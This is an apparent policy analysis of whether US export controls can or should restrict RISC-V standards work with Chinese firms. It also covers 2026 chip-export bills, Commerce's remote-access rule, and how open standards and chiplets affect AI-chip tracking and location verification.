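The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and technology. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which can include a circuit diagram or a spoken explanation. But the regulations exclude published information, meaning information made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Examples include library books, websites that anyone can read and talks at open conferences. RISC-V International puts its ratified specifications online free of charge, and its groups write most of their drafts in public repositories.

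The US control list has, however, long included unpublished technology for designing processor cores whose vector unit can perform more than two 32-bit floating-point calculations at once. Even a core with 256-bit vector registers can easily exceed that threshold, since it may perform eight at once. The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries, so Britain applies it too. It applies equally to Arm, x86 and RISC-V cores.

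SiFive therefore already needs a licence to give a Chinese customer the unpublished design of such a core. Kevin Krewell, a processor analyst at TIRIAS Research, made the same distinction in 2023, telling The China Project that Washington could stop SiFive from licensing high-performance cores to China but could do very little to stop Chinese companies from building RISC-V processors.

This undermines a comparison in the 2023 letter. The signers wanted Commerce to license RISC-V work much as it licenses other architecture technologies. But Commerce mainly licenses the design of cores, and that control already includes RISC-V cores. Intel and Arm also publish manuals describing their instructions, which anyone in China can download. Requiring a licence for work on the RISC-V specification would treat a free standard more strictly than its proprietary rivals' manuals.

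### Can deemed exports include published work?

For Warner's idea to work under the current rules, BIS would have to show that a contribution is technology subject to the regulations, that a foreign national received it inside the United States, and that the release needs a licence.

The export regulations do not apply to published contributions. An engineer who posts a proposed instruction in a public repository has made it available to everyone, including Huawei. Huawei's seat on the board does not change this, because holding a seat is not a release of technology.

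The second condition is also an awkward fit, because RISC-V's technical groups do much of their work online. If an American explains something unpublished to a colleague in Shenzhen, that is an ordinary export, which BIS can regulate without the deemed-export rule. The rule matters mainly for foreign employees of American companies and for meetings held in the United States.

The third condition conflicts with an exemption that BIS created after export controls on Huawei disrupted work on technical standards. When the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies did not know whether they could still discuss standards with Huawei's engineers. The engineering association IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, until Commerce clarified the rules. According to CSET, the controls forced American firms out of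 critical telecommunications standards bodies and made the US temporarily lose its leadership there.

BIS responded in 2020 with an exemption that let companies release less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence when working on standards. It extended the exemption to other listed organisations in 2022 and issued another rule in July 2024, partly to address continuing complaints from industry. The exemption lifts the additional licence requirement that comes with the Entity List, but not the separate control on designs for fast cores.

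| What an American engineer does | Do the regulations apply? | Is a licence needed today? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a draft instruction on a public website | No, because it is published | No |
| Discusses the draft in a technical group with Huawei's engineers | Only to unpublished information | Usually not, because of the standards exemption |
| Explains the unpublished design of a fast vector core to a colleague in China | Yes | Yes |
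| Licenses such a core to a company in China | Yes | Yes |

The difficult cases fall between the second and third rows. Suppose an engineer at a meeting defends a proposed matrix instruction by explaining how her company's next chip moves tiles between memory and the multipliers. The instruction will become public, but her explanation may not, and if it is detailed enough to help someone design the circuit, she may have exported controlled technology. Her employer has its own reason to prevent this, because she would also be revealing a trade secret to American competitors at the meeting.

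The current deemed-export authority therefore cannot cover contributions that are already published. It can cover some conversations about them, but the sensitive ones mostly require a licence already. Warner's proposal would have little effect unless BIS also withdrew the standards exemption from groups in which listed companies hold governance roles, which would recreate the problem of 2019.

### How the government could go further

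BIS could change the rules, because the exclusion for published information is part of its own regulations. It has made exceptions before. Since 2020, it has controlled some computer files for making guns even after someone posts them online.

An exception for RISC-V would invite a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. There is a precedent from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A panel of appeals judges ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. The question therefore remains somewhat open, but a government that required a licence to publish a processor manual could not be confident of winning.

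The alternative is to regulate what Americans do, regardless of what information they exchange. CSET considered this the only clear option for BIS, because RISC-V International is in Switzerland and BIS cannot stop it from publishing or exclude its Chinese members. BIS used the same power in October 2022 to require Americans to get licences before supporting advanced chip production in China.

But Congress gave BIS this power for a limited list of purposes, mainly concerning weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. In 2022 BIS could argue that advanced chips made in China would end up in weapons programmes. It would need a similar argument for RISC-V, an instruction set whose most common uses include disk controllers and earphones. That argument is easier to make for a matrix extension than for RISC-V as a whole.

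Two export lawyers described the legal position differently in 2023. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official now at Akin Gump, told Reuters that governments regulate open discussion of technology less often than physical products, but that doing so is not impossible. He thought the existing rules on chips could help provide a framework. Ron Oleynik of Holland & Knight told The China Project that restricting RISC-V "goes against the entire U.S. export control regime", since export controls generally do not apply to open-source, royalty-free technology. Both can be right, because Oleynik based his objection on the existing system, while Wolf was considering what the government might add to it.

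Oleynik pointed to sanctions as another possibility, because they prohibit dealings with particular people and companies rather than exports of particular technologies. Sanctions law has its own exemption for published information, so Americans could probably keep publishing, but they might have to stop working with Huawei on unfinished drafts. That would come closest to what Warner wants, though full sanctions on Huawei would also disrupt much trade unrelated to instruction sets.

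### Does know-how pass to China in meetings?

Supporters of restriction argue that the specification is the least important thing Chinese companies get from RISC-V International. The signers of the 2023 letter believed that much of the organization's work depended on American engineers, and that membership gave Chinese firms "mass access" to their expertise. An engineer who sits in such a group for years hears why experienced designers choose one idea over another. Serge Leef, whom CSIS quotes as a manager at DARPA, thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V was giving China a lead. He said Chinese companies could save 20 years of engineering and catch up with Western technology overnight.

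Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks some policymakers wrongly suppose that participants in these meetings disclose confidential technology. Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* summarises his argument from July 2024 that participants usually discuss what an instruction should do, so that software will run on every compliant product. CSIS takes the same view.

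Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American electronics designer, sent the White House a letter about the proposals, which Bunnie Studios published as *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*. Like RISC-V International, he compares the standard to a dictionary, and he adds that people can use a dictionary's words to write secret documents. He acknowledges that he would lose from restrictions because his own products contain RISC-V processors.

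The critics are mostly right, although Cory's "usually" is an important qualification. Engineers do learn from each other, and nobody can measure how much, but the learning goes both ways. Stream Computing and Alibaba have proposed their own matrix instruction sets, so American engineers may be learning as much as they teach in the area most relevant to AI.

Enough time has also passed to test Leef's prediction. Alibaba already had the free specification and free compilers when Arm refused to provide its fastest server cores, but it still took more than three years to announce the C950.

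American companies probably give China more through published software than through meetings. According to CSIS, Google, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm belong to RISE, a project that develops software for RISC-V, and so does the Chinese company ByteDance. When Google's engineers make Linux run better on RISC-V, Alibaba's servers benefit too. Jared Whitley, a former White House and Senate staff member, writes in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025) that Nvidia's decision to bring CUDA to RISC-V strengthened the ecosystem that China is building.

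This argument is stronger than the one about meetings, but it gives the proposals little support. A licence requirement for meetings would not cover published software, and one that did would also deprive American companies of each other's work unless they shared it only among themselves. They would then lose everyone else's unpaid contributions.

### Who would control the standard?

China's government and industry openly seek influence. The 2023 letter quoted Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who connected RISC-V with technological self-reliance. One aim of the new Chinese industry committee was the "internationalization of Chinese standards". Whitley counts more than 2,500 Chinese patents related to RISC-V, far more than the American total. Many of the Chinese patents came from universities linked to the military and from a research academy of the People's Liberation Army.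 He also reports that Chinese state agencies and sanctioned institutes put at least $50 million into RISC-V projects between 2018 and 2023, and that start-ups raised more than $1.1 billion.

The worry behind these figures is reasonable, because companies that write a standard can favour features that suit their own chips, and competitors then have to redesign theirs. But we cannot tell from the number of patents how many would obstruct an American design, since a patent on one way to build a RISC-V processor need not prevent someone from building one differently. The public money is modest for the chip industry, where designing a single advanced accelerator can cost more.

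Requiring American engineers to get a licence to take part, as proposed, would make the problem worse, because some would stay away and Chinese members would have a larger share of the votes. CSET expects standards work to continue without the Americans and doubts that Chinese chip design would suffer much. CSIS adds that some American firms would still need RISC-V but would have lost their say in it.

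The 2023 signers wanted to build an ecosystem with allies and keep China out. ITIF thinks American companies would end up with a "U.S.-only RISC-V" while other countries used the open version, and that they would have to develop expensive chips for both. Allies do seem unlikely to follow the US. The European Union is supporting a six-year, €240 million project to develop RISC-V chiplets, and the Indian government funds RISC-V processors of its own. Both are doing so partly to depend less on foreign suppliers, so they have little reason to accept a version of the standard that the US government controls.

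China would also keep everything that RISC-V International has already ratified, including the RVA23 profile. Americans could withhold only their future contributions. The most important of these for AI would be to the unfinished matrix extension, and Chinese companies have shown they can write one themselves.

CSET also expects start-ups to leave the United States, or to incorporate elsewhere from the beginning, if they cannot take part in RISC-V. A company with mostly foreign engineers could avoid the restrictions by moving abroad, but an American founder could not, because controls on US persons apply to American citizens wherever they live. Larger companies might return to a proprietary instruction set. Huang points out that this would benefit Arm, which is not American either.

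### Hidden flaws

Whitley claims that one compromised RISC-V chip in a power grid, data centre or weapons system could give Beijing a way into critical infrastructure. He wants the United States to review RISC-V hardware in important supply chains as strictly as China reviews Nvidia's chips.

A malicious designer can hide a fault in a processor, and finding it afterwards is extremely difficult. The danger comes from whoever designs and makes the chip. A Chinese company could hide the same fault in a processor that follows Arm. RISC-V processors can also be built by an American company with no Chinese involvement. A fault would be hard to hide in the public specification because engineers from competing companies read every line of it. Whitley supports his case with a report about malicious code from the AI company DeepSeek, but that report is irrelevant to processors.

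His proposal to review hardware makes sense for chips from suppliers the government distrusts, whatever instruction set they use, and it does not require American engineers to get licences. CSET suggests that the government support American participation in the standard, partly because more American reviewers would make it harder to introduce a weakness.

### Licences as a source of information

Critics have a weaker answer to the signers' other argument, that the government would learn from licence applications which Americans work with which Chinese organisations, and on what. Without this information, BIS cannot judge how much know-how passes to China, and think tanks' assurances that little of importance comes up in meetings do not replace it.

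Requiring licences would be a slow and burdensome way to collect this information, however. Engineers in a technical group exchange messages every day, while a licence application can take months. BIS would have to handle applications from students and hobbyists as well as from companies such as Nvidia. Andrew Huang feared that teachers would avoid RISC-V in class in case a student had links to an embargoed organisation. The government could learn much of this from public mailing lists and by requiring companies to report joint projects with listed organisations. Warner's request for guidance is closer to that approach, and BIS could act on it without deciding whether a public document is an export.

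The case against a general licence requirement is considerably stronger than the case for one. The requirement would slow American contributions to a standard that China already has, and it would not restrict Chinese access to foundries or memory. There is a better case for enforcing the existing control on core designs and for telling engineers more clearly at what point discussing an instruction becomes discussing a circuit.

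### What Congress has taken up instead

McCaul threatened legislation, but none seems to have followed. No bill introduced in 2026 appears to name RISC-V, and the main chip bills concern finished chips and the machines that make them. Some of the same people support these bills, including Jim Banks, who signed the 2023 letter as a House member and is now the leading Senate supporter of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

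| Measure | What it controls | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and other countries of concern | Expected in the annual defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | The whereabouts of advanced AI chips after export | Expected in the annual defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment and its servicing | Expected in the annual defence bill |
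| Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act | Nothing directly; it orders a report on how well the controls work | House committee approved it in April |
| Commerce rule on remote access | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, according to Lawfare. It would give Congress a power over chip exports similar to its power over arms sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the current version would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Senators shortened the ban from the two years in the House committee's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks,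 2026).

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have to make companies track where their exported AI chips are, or monitor stocks of them, so that officials could detect smuggling.

The Republican senator Pete Ricketts, the Democratic senator Andy Kim and the Republican representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) dates its introduction to 2 April and its approval by the House Foreign Affairs Committee to 22 April. The bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment within 150 days. During negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that ASML and other makers would instead need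 American permission to service them.

These bills would have opposite effects on a Chinese company that designs RISC-V accelerators. The AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily remove its strongest foreign competitor from the Chinese market. The MATCH Act would make it harder for SMIC to expand and maintain the production lines the company needs, which would matter far more to the company than losing American participants in standards meetings.

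The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act is the 2026 bill most likely to bring RISC-V back to Congress's attention. It would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how semiconductor controls have affected China, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). A serious report would almost have to cover the substitutes that Chinese companies have adopted, such as RISC-V.

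The three main bills depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senators put them into a package of amendments in July. Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

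Pressure for tougher controls grew in November, amid congressional inquiries into Nvidia and the diversion of chips to China. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that the proposed Senate amendments still included chip-security requirements and an export ban on very powerful chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills.

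The proposals are not yet law. Both houses still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

### Commerce's rule on remote access

The Commerce rule is already in force. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using the same chips over the internet in other countries' data centres. Moolenaar welcomed it as an important step in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

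Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster explain it, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or about 1,940 full Blackhole chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among sites, because data centres that work together through a network count as one. The requirement also applies if an operator bought the chips for other customers and later decides to serve Chinese ones. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

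## What more chip designers would mean for rules on AI computing

Commerce's remote-access rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides, regardless of who designed the chips. Other rules require action from the designer, such as reporting a sale, investigating a buyer or putting a security feature in the chip. Those rules are easiest to run when there are few designers, so RISC-V and UCIe could weaken them by helping many more firms design chips.

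*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to stop people from copying an algorithm. Officials can measure computing power. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including design and fabrication. New designers would affect only this concentration, and only at the design step.

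### What a regulator gains from few designers

If two companies sell most AI chips, officials can learn where most new computing power goes by asking those two companies. They can also check whether both companies vet their buyers properly. A security feature that both develop can reach most of the market.

It is much easier to put pressure on one dominant company than on ten smaller ones, and Nvidia showed how much one company can change. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records feed BIS audits. That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold, but the new requirement applies across many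 countries without a new law in any of them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Congress was about to question Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on how the company's advanced chips had reached China.

A concentrated market has not prevented smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia dominated the market. Many chips pass from the designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) says Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. BIS expects them to investigate warning signs and forbids them from deliberately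 staying ignorant. More designers would add to a problem that already exists with one dominant designer and many small resellers.

### Where each rule acts

| Instrument | Who has to act | Effect of many more designers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reports | Designer | Officials need reports from more companies |
| Customer checks | Designer, server builder, distributor | More compliance offices to supervise, some of them inexperienced |
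| Location check in firmware | Designer | More versions to write, test and keep secure |
| Presumption that advanced chips are controlled | Foundry, packager | More designers to approve, but the same factories |
| HBM licences | Memory maker | None, unless the new designs use other memory |
| Limit on remote access | Cloud provider and its suppliers | Small if someone adds up all the chips |
| Physical inspection | BIS or an auditor | Small, because inspectors can check any company's serial numbers |

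Open standards could therefore weaken the first three instruments most. The remote-access limit is also weak, because a supplier needs a licence only if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre above the limit. Suppose a data centre operator provides Chinese companies with 20 million TPP, well over the limit of 12 million, using chips bought in equal amounts from ten suppliers. Each supplier sold it 2 million TPP, equivalent to about 126 Nvidia H200s, and may not know about the other nine orders, whereas a single supplier would have known the total. The operator knows the total, but will not report it if it wants to evade the rule.

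### How much computing power a rule covers

Two hypothetical markets show why the point of control matters. In the first, the two largest designers supply 70% and 15% of new computing power, and many small firms supply the rest. In the second, ten designers supply 10% each. One foundry makes 90% of the chips in both markets.

| The rule binds | Shares of 70%, 15% and many small ones | Ten shares of 10% |
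|---|---|---|
| The two largest designers | 85% | 20% |
| Every designer with at least 5% | 85% | 100% |
| The foundry | 90% | 90% |

Coverage falls from 85% to 20% only because the rule stops at two companies. A law that applies to every designer above a certain size covers the whole of the second market, but officials have to supervise ten companies instead of two, and BIS is already short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would fully close that gap. Having more designers would weaken a voluntary agreement more than a law, since any of the ten could refuse to join and win customers from the others.

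Concentration at other steps limits the damage, because ten new designers would still have to deal with much the same few suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In the example, the index for designers falls from at least 5,125 to 1,000. The paper's figures for other steps are 2,030 for EDA tools, 4,174 for HBM and 8,100 for advanced packaging, although the last assumes that TSMC has 90% of the market, which is higher than other estimates.

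The foundry's 90% share can also overstate how effective a rule on it would be. If a Chinese foundry makes the other 10% for a Chinese designer, the rule doesn't reach the company that US controls are chiefly meant to stop.

Foundry controls still require some work for each designer. A designer that BIS has not yet approved can be provisionally "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent in China, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the customer checks and reports that foundries must make as a result. From 2027, a designer must also have applied for approval, and the provisional status then lasts only 180 days.

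That deadline was originally in April 2026. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS estimated that the delay would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. At that rate, industry could tolerate the paperwork for even a hundred more designers. The estimate leaves out the time BIS needs to find out who really owns each company, which is probably harder than the paperwork.

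### How a chip could prove roughly where it is

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass with the defence bill, is the clearest example of a rule that could depend on the designer. The Senate version that the U.S. Congress published in May 2025 required location verification on the product itself within 180 days. The June text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) allows a year and broadens the requirement to a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip. Examples in a House draft include site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

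A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the answer arrives and checks the signature.
4. It then calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

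If the signal's speed is v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t / 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is therefore at most 200 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and about 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

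Checking a chip's location by network delay is less precise than GPS but harder to fool, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An operator can make the chip seem further away by sending its traffic on a longer route, which may hide its location but cannot prove that it is in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections can also make a chip appear to be in the wrong place. This works only if the landmark estimates distance from normal internet delays, because no connection can beat a limit based on the speed of light. An attacker who takes over the landmark can report any delay.

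Distance alone does not always show which country a chip is in. A circle of 200 km around Hanoi, for example, extends into China, so the system would need several landmarks near such borders. It also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be running and connected to a network to respond. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a GPU in Singapore may be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can therefore detect smuggling but cannot replace the rule on remote access.

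### What the firmware has to do

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions. For a location check, it has to keep the secret key where the operator's programs cannot read it. If an operator could copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer the check in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. The chip must also refuse altered firmware and old versions with known flaws.

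The chip has to answer quickly because the landmark measures only the combined time for signing and signal travel. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the circle grows by 1,000 km. A designer can avoid most of this delay by having the chip do the slow cryptography before the timer starts and use a faster method for the timed answer.

A large company could do all of this. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and they estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million. A network of landmarks would cost another $2.5–12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according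 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's existing tool supports his account.

The same costs would be a larger share of a small company's revenue. Tenstorrent expected revenue of about $200 million in 2025, so its own landmark network would cost 1–6% of that. Ten designers with separate networks would together pay $25–125 million a year for much the same service, so they have an obvious reason to share one.

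### When many firms write the firmware

Ten versions of the firmware also give attackers ten chances to find a serious mistake. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets operators copy the key. With one designer, there is a 10% chance that the whole system fails. With ten designers working independently, the chance that at least one version fails is 65%, but each failure affects only a tenth of the chips. In both cases, an average of 10% of chips have broken firmware.

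Smugglers, however, would seek out the model with the broken firmware, and a tenth of the world's supply could be enough for them. A variety of chip designs therefore protects the system against total failure but makes it easier to evade.

The location data would also be split among more companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that companies would hold the data and would alert the authorities only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is a good answer to fears of government surveillance. But if a broker buys a few hundred chips from each of ten designers and some from each batch go missing, each designer may see too few losses to become suspicious. A central register of chips, which IAPS recommends, would reveal the pattern if every designer contributed to it.

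Physical checks depend much less on the designer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Staff there would need training to recognise fakes. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that people linked to the server builder Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, raises a sound objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance, so a company might have time to prepare.

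CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings, according to Tavenner. They still recommend inspections as a supplement. Inspections might catch more per dollar than pings for a designer that sells only a few thousand chips abroad, because writing and maintaining secure firmware costs almost as much for a few chips as for many.

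### Open security cores

New designers can use existing open designs for this technology. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched with other partners in 2019, is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a system that stores keys and checks firmware before it runs. It contains a small RISC-V processor and circuits for cryptography. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a similar open design meant to go inside data-centre chips, and it uses one of the VeeR RISC-V cores. A regulator could test one such design thoroughly and accept it from every designer that installed it correctly, so supervising ten designers might be little harder than supervising two.

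Open designs also make location checks easier to trust. A foreign customer may suspect that a location check hides a way to spy on the chip or switch it off. If the design is published, the customer's engineers can look for one. They cannot easily confirm that the foundry made exactly the published circuits, but they can examine far more than they could with a proprietary core.

A root of trust supplies only part of a location check. Someone still has to write the timed exchange, load a key into each chip at the factory and run the landmarks. The accelerator's matrix units must also be unable to work without the core. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the security chip answering pings in Singapore and ship the accelerator to China. Each designer has to build that connection into its own hardware, and could get it wrong even when the core is sound.

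Sharing a core also brings back the risk that one flaw could affect every chip that uses it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker who found a flaw in a required mechanism might locate or disable chips in American military and government systems. A common open core would make such a flaw more useful to attackers, though more people would be looking for it. Regulators could reduce the risk by approving two or three independent cores and limiting what each can do. A circuit that can only sign a number and return it is much safer than one that can also shut down the accelerator.

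Open designs do not give a government power over designers it could not already control. A Chinese company could use OpenTitan for its own security and leave out the location check, and an American rule would not affect it as long as it used Chinese factories. If designers publish their firmware and let customers change anything in it, customers could also remove the check. The usual solution is to let everyone read the code but have the chip run only versions the designer has signed, which takes away some of the freedom that attracts people to open hardware.

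### Who answers for a package with dies from several firms?

Suppose a Korean firm designs the arithmetic dies for an accelerator, an American firm supplies the die that connects it to the network, and a company in Taiwan joins them with UCIe links. US export rules apply to each shipment, so no single firm is responsible for everything. Whoever exports the finished package has to classify it and get any licence it needs. A firm that sold one of the dies is generally not liable for a later diversion it had no reason to suspect.

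The package's exporter may have trouble meeting its duty because it needs accurate figures from every supplier to calculate the TPP. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that foundries may also struggle to assess a chip's performance, because contracts may forbid them from analysing a customer's design files and they may not be able to judge performance from those files anyway. BIS therefore relies on transistor counts, which foundries and packagers can compare. If a package contains dies from three foundries, the packager has to get the counts from all three.

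A location check also raises the technical question of which die should respond on behalf of the others. The network die is the natural choice, but it should respond only if the arithmetic dies beside it match those on record. UCIe 4.0's protected reports of a chiplet's state could help confirm the match once products support them.

Regulators could settle most of the legal uncertainty by holding the company that sells the finished package responsible for the whole package. Intel accepted that responsibility commercially in 2018, when it put AMD's graphics chip in its own package. A start-up that buys most of its chiplets might find this too risky, in which case the packager or a larger partner would have to take responsibility.

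A successful chiplet market would also create a trade in unpackaged arithmetic dies. Such a die has no power supply or network connection, so it cannot respond to a ping, and a smuggler could have it assembled in China. TSMC's experience with Sophgo shows that this danger is real. The useful checks on bare dies are at the foundry that makes them and the packager that receives them.
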